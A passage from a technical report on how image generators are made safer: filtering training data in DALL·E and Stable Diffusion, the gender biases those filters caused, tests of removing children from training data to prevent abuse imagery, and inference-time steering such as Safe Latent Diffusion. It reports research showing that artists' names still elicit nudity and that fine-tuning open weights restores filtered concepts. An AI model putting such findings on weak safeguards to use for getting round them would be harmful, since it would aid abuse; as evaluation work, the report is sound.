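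OpenAI then removed the near-duplicates. Checking every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the team grouped similar images into clusters and searched only within each cluster. In a test on part of the data, searching the clusters from one grouping found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and searching those from five different groupings found 97%.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the safety filters. OpenAI again trained two models with the same settings, and human judges slightly preferred the one trained without duplicates. That model never reproduced a training image in the same test of 50,000 captions. The result also matters for unsafe content, since Thiel warned that repeated copies of an abuse image reinforce the victim's likeness. OpenAI didn't measure whether deduplication changed the share of sexual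 images or the balance between women and men.

### A looser filter for DALL·E 3

For the next generation, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied on narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). The company says this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

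The system card doesn't give the numbers behind this claim. It does report that pictures of people in an early trial tended to show young white women. A GLIDE model had drawn almost no female chief executives, so the imbalance seems to have reversed. But the looser filter may have had little to do with it, because DALL·E 3 also had new captions and some licensed images, and ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before the image model received them. The people in the trial may also have asked for pictures of women more often.

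Early versions of DALL·E 3 also drew suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, for some harmless prompts. These prompts included descriptions of a shocked woman called Sarah with her mouth open and her arms folded, and of a person enjoying a picnic. Loosening the filter may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility, and it reports no test of DALL·E 3 with the stricter filter.

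These pictures count against the idea that good captions protect harmless prompts, because DALL·E 3 learned from detailed machine-written captions. A possible explanation is that the captioning program described the setting and the clothes but not how revealing the clothes were, which would have left mildly suggestive training pictures with harmless captions.

Before launch, OpenAI added a classifier for generated images and a form of steering that moves the image away from what the classifier flags. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. We can't tell how large the improvement was without the rate for the early version.

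### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, loosened a strict filter within weeks. Version 1.5 was trained on LAION images with no filter for sexual content. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the developers removed images based on p_unsafe, the score from LAION's classifier. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, which adapts the developers' documentation, gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. LAION's later "research-safe" list uses a cut-off of 0.45 and leaves out about 3% of the images, so the cut-off for version 2.0 would have excluded more.

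Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) concedes that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company says the new dataset greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality from filtering, but they removed only 1.2% of their images. The Stable Diffusion filter removed many harmless pictures, many of which evidently showed people.

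Version 2.1 followed in December, with a filter that Stability AI said still removed adult content but was less aggressive. According to the model card, the base model of version 2.0 had trained for 1.4 million steps with the cut-off of 0.1. The developers trained it for another 220,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98. For this last 14% of the training, the filter excluded only images that LAION's classifier rated almost certainly unsafe. The higher-resolution version had a similar final stage of 155,000 steps, about 8% of its training.

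So researchers are only partly right when they describe version 2.1 as a filtered model. Ghosh and Caliskan found sexualised pictures of Latin American women in its output. This shows that the pattern can survive strict filtering followed by very weak filtering, but not that it would have survived strict filtering throughout.

Users of version 2.0 also complained that they could no longer easily make pictures of celebrities or imitate living artists such as Greg Rutkowski (Fortune, 2022). Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said that only the loss of sexual content came from cleaning the data and that the other changes came from how the model encodes text. This is plausible, because version 2.0 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a text encoder developed by LAION. Many users apparently blamed the filter for effects of the new encoder.

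Some also objected to the filter itself. The Decoder quotes a moderator of the online community Unstable Diffusion, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. He added that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model that includes both sexual content and images of children. Thiel made a similar argument a year later, suggesting that one or the other be removed from any dataset still in use. By Mostaque's reasoning, version 2.1's cut-off of 0.98 was a step back, since it probably let many sexual images back in without removing the images of children.

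### Versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared three releases of Stable Diffusion. They collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, including 500 from the message board 4chan and 404 from Lexica, and generated ten pictures per prompt with each version. They used Stable Diffusion's own safety checker to label the pictures. In a separate test, they generated 50 faces for each of ten occupations. The cut-offs in the table come from the model card, and the last row is a count from Wu and colleagues' results.

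| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | October 2022 | December 2022 | July 2023 |
| Parameters of the image network | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Filter for sexual images | None | Cut-off 0.1, later 0.98 | Not disclosed |
| Unsafe output rate | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| Occupations shown with only one gender | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The rate of unsafe outputs fell by about 31% from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 and by 46% from 1.5 to XL. Wu and colleagues attribute these drops to different levels of filtering. That explanation is reasonable for 2.1, although the text encoder changed too, but it's a guess for XL, because Stability AI hasn't disclosed how it filtered the data and XL's network is three times as large.

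The safety checker is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested it on 1,992 pictures that two of them had labelled by hand. It was right 80.2% of the time, but 1,697 of the pictures were safe, so labelling every picture safe would have been right 85.2% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues had rejected the same checker for its high rate of false positives. Wu and colleagues also ran a second classifier on a sample of 2,250 pictures. It ranked the three versions in the same order but found a smaller decline, from 16.3% to 10.1%, compared with 17.5% to 6.5% for the safety checker on the same sample. The decline is probably real, but its estimated size varies considerably with the classifier used.

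### Nudity through artists' names

Sexual content remained in version 2.1 mainly when the prompt didn't ask for it directly. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images than 1.5 when prompts used explicit sexual words, but it often produced nude women when prompts named a painter known for nudes. For example, both versions produced nudes for "low-poly art by Bouguereau", a nineteenth-century French painter, and neither produced the low-poly style, which builds a picture from flat geometric shapes.

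One prompt named Milo Manara, an Italian artist known for erotic comics, and asked for one of his characters "with clothes". Version 1.5 left the clothes out, and version 2.1 drew clothes that didn't cover the breasts or genitals. XL drew clothed figures for this prompt and also followed the requested style for the other artists.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the older versions had linked certain artists' names to nudity without learning the artists' styles. This is another example of skew in caption words, and it could survive a filter if the classifier scores paintings lower than photographs. The weak filter in the last stage of training could also have restored the link. Wu and colleagues didn't test version 2.0, which never had that stage, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

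The examples illustrate how the models improved but not how often, because Wu and colleagues looked for prompts with an unsafe rate of at least 50% in version 1.5 and below 50% in XL. They also checked whether XL's safe pictures matched the request. The pictures plausibly matched for all 29 prompts with indirect sexual references, mostly artists' names, but matched only in part for 19 of 21 prompts with explicit sexual words. XL may not have learned to draw explicit content, or another safeguard may suppress it.

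The improvement was limited to sexual images. Two of the researchers judged by eye that all three versions were about equally unsafe on violent, disturbing, hateful and political prompts. They had only 30 prompts across these categories, but a filter based on LAION's score for sexual content wouldn't be expected to reduce violence much.

### More stereotyped occupations

Wu and colleagues also found that gender stereotypes became stronger from version to version. In XL, eight of the ten occupations had clear faces of only one gender. The share of men among cooks rose from 55% in version 1.5 to 72% in 2.1 and 100% in XL.

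Most occupations skewed further toward the gender that already dominated them, which looks more like the result of a change in the text encoder, or in how strongly the model follows a word, than of filtering. OpenAI's experience with GLIDE gives a reason to suspect the filter, but a filter that removes too many women should make every occupation more male. Nurses and flight attendants were always women in all three versions, and housekeepers nearly always were. Chief executives went from 98% men in the unfiltered version 1.5 to 91% in version 2.1.

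A few descriptive words fit the filter explanation better. For "attractive person", the share of women was 82% in version 1.5, 63% in version 2.1 and 81% in XL. For "emotional person", it fell from 87% to about 19%, then rose to 66%, and "exotic person" follows the same pattern. Sexualised pictures of women may well be common under such words, so a strict filter would remove women there first. But with about 50 pictures per word, sampling error alone is over ten percentage points either way, and other words in the test show no such drop.

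Some changes clearly have other causes. The share of people who look Asian in pictures of a "poor person" rose from 25.5% in version 1.5 to 70.5% in XL, and there is no obvious way a filter for sexual images could cause that increase. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training set for XL contained new, stereotyped pictures of Asian people, but the data aren't public.

### Seventeen open-weight models

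For a broader comparison in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues ran their 10,000 test prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The rate of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or about 20 points over the period. The rates for hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while the rate for nudity stayed flat.

The trend is fairly loose. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe output rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean every newer model had a higher rate than every older one. If the models were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 1.5% of the time, but they probably aren't, because models from the same developer tend to share data and methods.

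This result may not contradict the decline from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL, because the prompts were different. Most of Wu and colleagues' prompts were sexual, but only two of Friedrich and colleagues' nine unsafe categories are about nudity or sex. If developers filter mainly for sexual images, newer models can become safer on the first set of prompts and less safe on the second. Friedrich and colleagues explain the flat line for nudity this way, which agrees with their finding that filtering reduces nudity far more than violence.

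Newer models draw more realistic pictures, which may raise the measured rate in the same way as fine-tuning PRX on harmless pictures did. The overall increase therefore doesn't have to mean that developers became careless. Increasing the model's size alone didn't raise the rate. A PRX model three times as large, with 3.6 billion parameters, had rates of 16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% with the original data, compared with 16.6% and 20.6% for the smaller model. If better models explain the trend, their improvement must come from factors such as training data and fine-tuning rather than the number of parameters.

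Developers also differ in what they try to prevent. A company may filter out illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of real people, but still allow violence and weapons. Its model can meet the company's own policy and still do badly on LlavaGuard's nine categories. The survey can't separate these explanations because it measures finished models whose developers changed the data, the encoder, the later training and the policy together.

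### What developers disclose

Friedrich and colleagues ask for more transparency about the safety measures in released models. OpenAI and Black Forest Labs mention screening their training data, but outsiders can't tell from that how strict the filters were or which people they removed.

The documents from 2022 show that a few published numbers can reveal a lot about a filter. The model card for Stable Diffusion 2 lists the classifier, the cut-offs and the number of training steps at each cut-off, so readers can see that version 2.1 finished training with a very permissive filter. OpenAI's keyword counts showed that its filter affected women more than men, without exposing any training images. The company took only a few minutes to count the words in hundreds of millions of captions.

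## Tests of removing a whole concept from the data

The filters in these releases removed pictures that were objectionable in themselves. Child sexual abuse material is harder to prevent this way because, as Thiel pointed out, a model may be able to combine what it has learned separately from legal pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Deleting every illegal image therefore doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to make new ones.

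To prevent the combination, a developer has to remove at least one of its concepts from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE without pictures of people, and its researchers then couldn't get the model to draw a person. Few customers want a generator that can't draw people, so child-safety organisations have proposed something narrower.

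### The Safety by Design proposal

The best-known version of this argument is in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology, and seven companies, including Stability AI and Hugging Face. The paper argues that a model can become able to generate child abuse images even if its training data contains none, because some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. It says developers should therefore address the risk of training a model on both.

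Thorn's detailed recommendation for open-source models is that developers "make best efforts to not include images/videos of children" in datasets that contain adult sexual content. A developer can comply by leaving out either the images and videos of children or the sexual content. For programs that make people in a picture look younger, Thorn recommends leaving out the sexual content.

Thorn expects this separation to make models harder for offenders to misuse, with or without fine-tuning, and less likely to produce abuse images from innocent prompts. It rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades. It doesn't claim that separation makes abuse images impossible, and it warns that excessive cleaning could make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

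Nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to the general principles in April 2024, according to Thorn (2024). The commitments leave some room for interpretation. Meta (2024) promised to apply the principles "as appropriate", while Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* specifically includes separating depictions of children in its training data. Thorn also sets no minimum accuracy for the filters and treats accuracy as something each company can adjust.

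### A definition of success

Creţu and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether removing children from the training data achieves its purpose. They chose to filter out children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

They first needed a definition of success. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so nobody can prove that a model will never produce a certain kind of picture. The researchers instead ask how long a particular attacker would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. Let $Q$ be the smallest number of attempts for which this chance reaches 95%. The defence works against that attacker if

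$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to modify the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is a very long period, such as 20 years. For a hosted model that users can't modify, $t_1$ is zero and the defence has to make $Q$ enormous. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues think modification should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

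This is a demanding standard. If an attempt takes ten seconds, twenty years allows about 63 million attempts, and the defence succeeds only if fewer than one attempt in about 21 million produces the unwanted picture. A filter that cuts the attack's success rate to a half, or even a tenth, falls far short of that.

### How many child images the filters miss

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic child-detection methods on hand-labelled samples from two collections of captioned web images. CC3M was heavily filtered for accurate captions, and LAION-Face is the part of LAION-400M in which a program found human faces. The CC3M sample contained 1,675 pictures of children and the LAION-Face sample contained 237. The counts include paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a child's body, because a model could learn a child's shape from them.

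| Best detector using | Child images found, CC3M | False alarms, CC3M | Child images found, LAION-Face | False alarms, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Images only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

False alarms are the share of child-free pictures that the detector flagged. Detectors that use both captions and images find the most children, but even the best one misses about one in 16. About 7% of CC3M's pictures show a child. If the English part of LAION-5B has the same share, this detector would leave roughly 10 million pictures of children in it.

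Caetano and colleagues measured a 99.0% detection rate for a similar method, according to Creţu and colleagues. That test used only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and it didn't count drawings, so it was probably easier. Even at 99%, well over a million pictures would remain in a set of that size.

The researchers used one filter for both collections. It was the best detector on CC3M but found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face. A slightly better detector for LAION-Face would have taken too long and cost $23,400. The researchers estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children stayed in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. The filter also removed 27% of CC3M, and about three-quarters of those pictures showed no child.

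The cost of filtering seems a smaller obstacle for a large company than Creţu and colleagues suggest. Their filter processed LAION-Face in nine days on eight processors. At the same speed per processor, the English part of LAION-5B would take about five days on a thousand processors. The pictures the filter misses are the harder problem, because more computing power doesn't make a detector more accurate.

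### A child wearing glasses

Creating abuse images for a test is illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues tested a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because these can also affect whether a viewer recognises someone as a child. They trained models with the architecture of early Stable Diffusion on each collection, with and without the filter, and kept the other training conditions the same. Paid raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

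The filter lowered raters' confidence that a picture showed the stand-in by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for CC3M and 2.1 points for LAION-Face. But an attacker would still need only 12 attempts with the CC3M model, or 9 with the LAION-Face model, for a 95% chance of success. This implies that 22–24% of attempts succeeded with the CC3M model and 28–31% with the LAION-Face model. Under the researchers' definition, the defence fails by a wide margin.

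The people in the successful pictures also looked older with the filter, about 15 on average compared with 7 or 8 without it. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so these pictures are still failures of the defence, but the number of attempts understates the filter's effect. The count is also less certain, because many of the pictures must have shown someone close to 18, where raters can easily disagree, and a picture counted as a success even if a rater was only slightly confident.

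Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further and restore most of what a filter removed. After this training, producing the filtered content took no more attempts with the filtered LAION-Face model than with the unfiltered one, and one more with the filtered CC3M model than with its unfiltered counterpart. Creţu and colleagues therefore conclude that current filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Thorn had written its detailed recommendation for open models and expected separation to hinder misuse even after fine-tuning.

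A better detector might help a closed model. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. The model never drew the character in more than 100 attempts. After further training, it could draw the character and add glasses to it. So in this test, perfect filtering stopped ordinary users but not people with access to the weights.

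Children may be harder to remove than a cartoon animal, however. A model trained without images of children is still trained on images of millions of adults. It might produce something childlike by drawing a smaller person with a rounder face, and the Pokémon test can't show whether it would.

### Effects on ordinary pictures

A developer who removes children from the training data gives up ordinary pictures of them, such as illustrations for schoolbooks or birthday cards. Creţu and colleagues also looked for less obvious losses by generating 50 pictures per model for each of the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground", and asking raters to judge them.

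The filtered model trained on LAION-Face drew recognisable playgrounds less often. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, so the researchers suspect that filtering out children also removed most of the playgrounds. The filter had no such effect with CC3M, which has many pictures without people. Both filtered models drew older-looking mothers. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other artistic styles.

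However, raters recognised women as often as before, and recognised mothers more often in some cases, perhaps because fewer children appeared beside them. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, though it is an average and can hide changes for particular words.

A filter with fewer false alarms removed two of the side effects on LAION-Face but produced new ones on CC3M, where the model drew fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Creţu and colleagues expect larger training sets to make playgrounds easier to draw again, because more pictures of them would survive the filter. But the balance would remain distorted, because if the filter removes more pictures of young mothers than of older ones, the model will draw older mothers however large the training set is.

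The other way to follow Thorn's recommendation is to keep images of children in the training data and remove the sexual content. This suits most products better, since far more customers need to draw a child than need pornography. Evidence from other filters suggests that the removal would also be incomplete. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering reduced nudity by only 40%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still draw nudes after training on filtered data. Creţu and colleagues didn't test this option, so their results can't show whether it is better to remove images of children or sexual content.

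### Partial protection

A supporter of the proposal could reply that a measure can be worthwhile without preventing all abuse. This argument is most convincing for removing abuse images themselves. Thorn recommends that developers always detect, remove and report these images, partly because a model trained on them could reproduce a particular one. Preventing this protects real victims whether or not the model can combine concepts, and there are far too few such images for their removal to harm the model's other abilities. Nothing in the evaluation by Creţu and colleagues counts against removing them.

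The case for removing all images of children is weaker, because it depends on making misuse harder, and a few more attempts will not discourage highly motivated offenders. Creţu and colleagues point out that these offenders already break the law to obtain such material, may share the expense of computers, and may rather wait days than risk obtaining real abuse images.

On a hosted service, though, each extra attempt is another chance to catch the offender. Suppose, using invented figures, that the service detects half of all attempts and closes the account at once. If 90% of attempts would produce the unwanted picture, the user obtains one before detection about 47% of the time. If a filter cuts the success rate to 25%, that chance falls to 20%. The filter more than halves the number of successful offenders, although it would fail badly as the only defence. The benefit is smaller if offenders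 open several accounts, a possibility noted by Creţu and colleagues. They tested the filter alone and call for research on how it works alongside other safeguards.

Thorn also expects separation to reduce abusive output from innocent prompts, which a filter could do even if a determined attacker could get around it. Creţu and colleagues measured only deliberate attempts, so this claim remains untested. It's plausible for words that the training captions link to both youth and sexual content, since removing either kind of picture would weaken the link.

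For an open-weight model, the remaining benefit is small. One person can undo the filtering and share the modified model, and nobody monitors the attempts. A developer would be giving up ordinary pictures of children mainly to reduce accidental output and to inconvenience unskilled offenders until someone shares a modified copy.

### What a stand-in can prove

The test with glasses shows that the filter didn't remove the concept of a child, because the models could still draw children and give them an attribute the attacker had chosen. Even if glasses have nothing in common with sexual content, this result refutes the claim that filtering with today's detectors makes a model unable to depict children.

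The test doesn't measure how easily the same models would produce abuse images. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that such images are more complex, and that their own pictures showed faces, often without bodies, and that any visible bodies were clothed. Putting glasses on a face changes a small part of the picture, while abuse images may involve poses and contact between people that a model draws badly even with adults, so producing them could take many more attempts.

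The stand-in is also easier because the model could learn the combination directly from examples, a point Creţu and colleagues don't discuss. Their filter was designed to remove children, but it missed about half a million pictures of them in LAION-Face, and some of those children presumably wear glasses. If a developer has removed all abuse images, a model has no such examples and must rely entirely on combining what it learned separately. A stricter test would also remove every remaining picture of a child with glasses, by hand if necessary, while keeping some pictures of children without glasses.

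The experiment's training sets were far smaller than those of commercial models, which makes the filter look better than it might in practice. With the same detector, a larger dataset leaves more images of children after filtering, and a model trained on it is usually better at combining concepts. The LAION-Face model, which had more data, needed fewer attempts than the CC3M model. It's unclear whether the effect of dataset size outweighs the effect of using an easier stand-in.

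A successful test would have been even harder to interpret. If a filtered model had produced no child with glasses in 1,000 attempts, its true rate of producing one could still have been as high as 0.3%, or about one in 330, which is far higher than one in 21 million. Researchers would also still have had to assume that sexual content behaves like glasses. Tests with stand-ins are therefore much better at showing that a defence is weak than at showing that it is strong.

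### Legal limits on direct testing

In many places, it would be a crime to test directly whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images, even under strict supervision. Creţu and colleagues say it is illegal in the countries where they work. Thorn advises developers to consult lawyers and suggests an indirect test, which checks separately whether a model can draw adult sexual content and whether it can draw realistic children. If the model does both readily and is generally good at combining concepts, it can probably produce abuse images. Thorn admits that researchers don't yet know exactly when models can combine what they have learned, so this test can identify a likely risk but not measure it.

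The United Kingdom has created a legal route for direct tests. Ministers can permit relevant organisations to possess image generators made for child sexual abuse, for purposes such as testing what the models can do, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. An earlier announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Section 112 of the Act, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lists the offences for which authorised testers can have a defence, including those concerning indecent photographs of children.

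The defence doesn't cover research in general, so a university team would need authorisation to repeat the experiment by Creţu and colleagues with real abuse images. The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years, but this was not yet in force in late August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers. So the Act doesn't require the developer of an ordinary image generator to separate children from adult content, though authorised tests could show whether doing so works.

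EU law will put more pressure on developers. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover both using such a system and putting it on the market, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

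*EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the provisional deal of May 2026 also bans systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such content. The ban can therefore apply to general-purpose generators, even though they are not built for this purpose. A developer that relies on filtering would need evidence that its filter is a reasonable measure. Where the law forbids direct tests, that evidence has to come from tests on stand-ins, separate tests of the two ingredients, and published detection rates for the filter.

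## Trials of steering during generation

In the PRX experiment, filtering reduced the number of unsafe pictures generated from adversarial prompts by about a fifth. To prevent more of them, a developer can add inference-time steering, which needs little or no further training. The best-known methods build on the guidance that most generators already use.

### Guidance and negative prompts

To make guidance possible, developers leave out the caption for a random share of the training examples. The network then learns to estimate the noise in a picture both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the software obtains both estimates for the half-finished picture $z_t$ and combines them:

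$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the estimate without a prompt and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)$ is the estimate with the prompt $p$. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. If the guidance scale $s_g$ is 1, the software uses the prompted estimate. At higher values it goes further in the same direction, and Schramowski and colleagues give 20 as the usual upper limit. This method is called classifier-free guidance because it needs no separate classifier to judge whether the picture matches the prompt.

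A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. The software uses the estimate for that description, $S$, in place of the estimate without a prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\big)$$

Each step now moves away from the unwanted content as well as towards the prompt. This requires no extra computation, since the software still computes two estimates per step. But $s_g$ sets the strength of both movements, so a developer can't steer strongly towards the prompt and only weakly away from nudity. Schramowski and colleagues found that negative prompts always changed the picture significantly. Users also lose a useful tool if a service reserves the negative prompt for safety.

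### The safety term in Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the ordinary guidance formula and subtracts a safety term $\gamma_t$, which uses a third estimate:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma_t\big)$$

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big) + s_m\,\nu_t$$

The description $S$ is a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft", which a developer can change. Each noise estimate is a grid of numbers, and the weight $\mu$ is calculated separately for every position in the grid:

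$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,|\phi|) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\phi = s_S\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\big)$$

(The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.)

The threshold $\lambda$ determines which positions the software corrects. It is meant to select only those where the prompt is leading towards the unsafe concept, and a higher threshold includes more of them. The safety scale $s_S$ determines how quickly the correction reaches full strength. With a scale of 2,000, any difference larger than 0.0005 is corrected at full strength, so the threshold usually matters more.

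The other two settings control timing. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, the software leaves $\gamma_t$ out so that the picture's overall composition can form. Momentum, $\nu_t$, is a running average of earlier corrections:

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

Momentum builds up even during the warm-up and strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. This helps remove unsafe content that already fills much of the picture when steering begins. Schramowski and colleagues recommend four combinations of settings for generating images in around 50 steps.

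| Setting | Warm-up steps, $\delta$ | Safety scale, $s_S$ | Threshold, $\lambda$ | Momentum scale, $s_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The weak setting usually removes splatters of blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in oil paintings. For prompts that would produce nudity, the medium setting tends to add a bikini, and stronger settings tend to add progressively more clothing, such as a dress.

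### Results on the I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", a set they built from real users' prompts. They searched Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying", "nudity" and "vandalism", and collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each. This left 4,703 unique prompts in seven categories. Most are not openly offensive, and a program that scores text for toxicity flagged only 1.5% of the full set.

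Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures per prompt. A picture counted as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet found exposed genitals.

| Steering | Inappropriate pictures, all prompts | Sexual prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 35% |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% |
| Safety guidance, weak | 29% | 23% |
| Safety guidance, medium | 19% | 14% |
| Safety guidance, strong | 13% | 9% |
| Safety guidance, maximum | 9% | 6% |

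The maximum setting removed over three-quarters of the inappropriate pictures. The true reduction may be larger, because Q16 often flags harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that its false alarm rate is about the same as the share of pictures still flagged under the maximum setting. If 9% of harmless pictures are wrongly flagged and the classifiers miss no inappropriate ones, then about 4% of pictures made under the strong setting are truly inappropriate, rather than the 13% that were flagged.

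Steering works much less well on some prompts than it does on average. If a user tries 25 of the test prompts, the worst of them will produce inappropriate pictures about 96% of the time without steering, 72% with the strong setting and 60% with the maximum setting. For sexual prompts, the maximum setting lowers this to 36%. False alarms inflate these figures, since Q16 may flag every picture from the same harmless prompt, but it is still clear that steering works much better on some prompts than on others.

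Stronger steering also reduced image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance on everyday captions rose from 14.4 to 18.3 with the strong setting. People noticed less of a loss in a user study, where about 63% of judgements rated the steered picture at least as good as the original.

### What remained for "[country] body"

The country prompts test whether steering can correct an uneven default. With the strong setting, the share of nude pictures for Japan fell from over 75% to 12%, and the average for the 50 countries fell from 35% to 9.25%. Japan's share was more than twice the average before steering and about 1.3 times afterwards.

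With 100 pictures per country, Japan's 12% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so it may not differ from the average. The evidence that some skew survived comes from all 50 countries together. Schramowski and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.52 between countries' rates with and without steering, meaning that countries with more nudity before steering still tended to have more afterwards. They conclude that steering alone can't fully correct such a bias and that the dataset itself needs work.

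### Why skewed words are harder to steer

An idealised example, with figures invented for this report, shows how skew can weaken steering. Suppose revealing clothes appear in 5% of all training pictures, 90% of those that match the unsafe concept, 30% of those captioned with one word and 10% of those captioned with another. Suppose also that guidance has a strength of 3 and safety guidance a strength of 1.

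It is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If pictures differed only in this one feature and the software sampled perfectly, the odds of revealing clothes would be

$$O = O_0\left(\frac{O_w}{O_0}\right)^{3}\left(\frac{O_S}{O_0}\right)^{-1}$$

where $O_0$, $O_w$ and $O_S$ are the odds among all pictures, among those for the word and among those for the unsafe concept. For the first word, $O_0=0.053$ and $O_w=0.43$, so the word raises the odds about eightfold. Guidance cubes this factor, which gives odds of 28, or 97%. Safety guidance then divides the odds by $O_S/O_0=171$, which leaves 0.17, or 14%.

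| Share of the word's training pictures with revealing clothes | Output with guidance | Output with guidance and steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 14% |
| 10% | 33% | 0.3% |

Guidance turns a threefold difference between the two words in the data into a far larger difference in the odds of revealing clothes. Steering then divides the odds by the same number for both words, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The steered model still draws revealing clothes nearly fifty times as often for the first word as for the second.

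To bring the first word down to 0.3% as well, the developer would need to raise the safety strength from 1 to about 1.8. The stronger steering would apply to every prompt, including those for swimwear catalogues. Changing the data would be more precise, and in this example even a partial correction makes steering much more effective. If reweighting reduced the first word's share from 30% to 20% and the overall share stayed at 5%, the steered output would fall from 14% to about 3%.

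Real samplers only approximate this calculation. They add up noise estimates step by step, which doesn't exactly reproduce the multiplied odds, and a safety concept with 20 terms describes each of them only loosely. The example also doesn't multiply the safety term by the guidance scale $s_g$, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. With that multiplication, the push away from the concept would have a strength of 3 when the safety term is at its cap. The ideal formula would then leave almost no revealing clothes for either word, but the real method still left nudity in about 9% of the country pictures.

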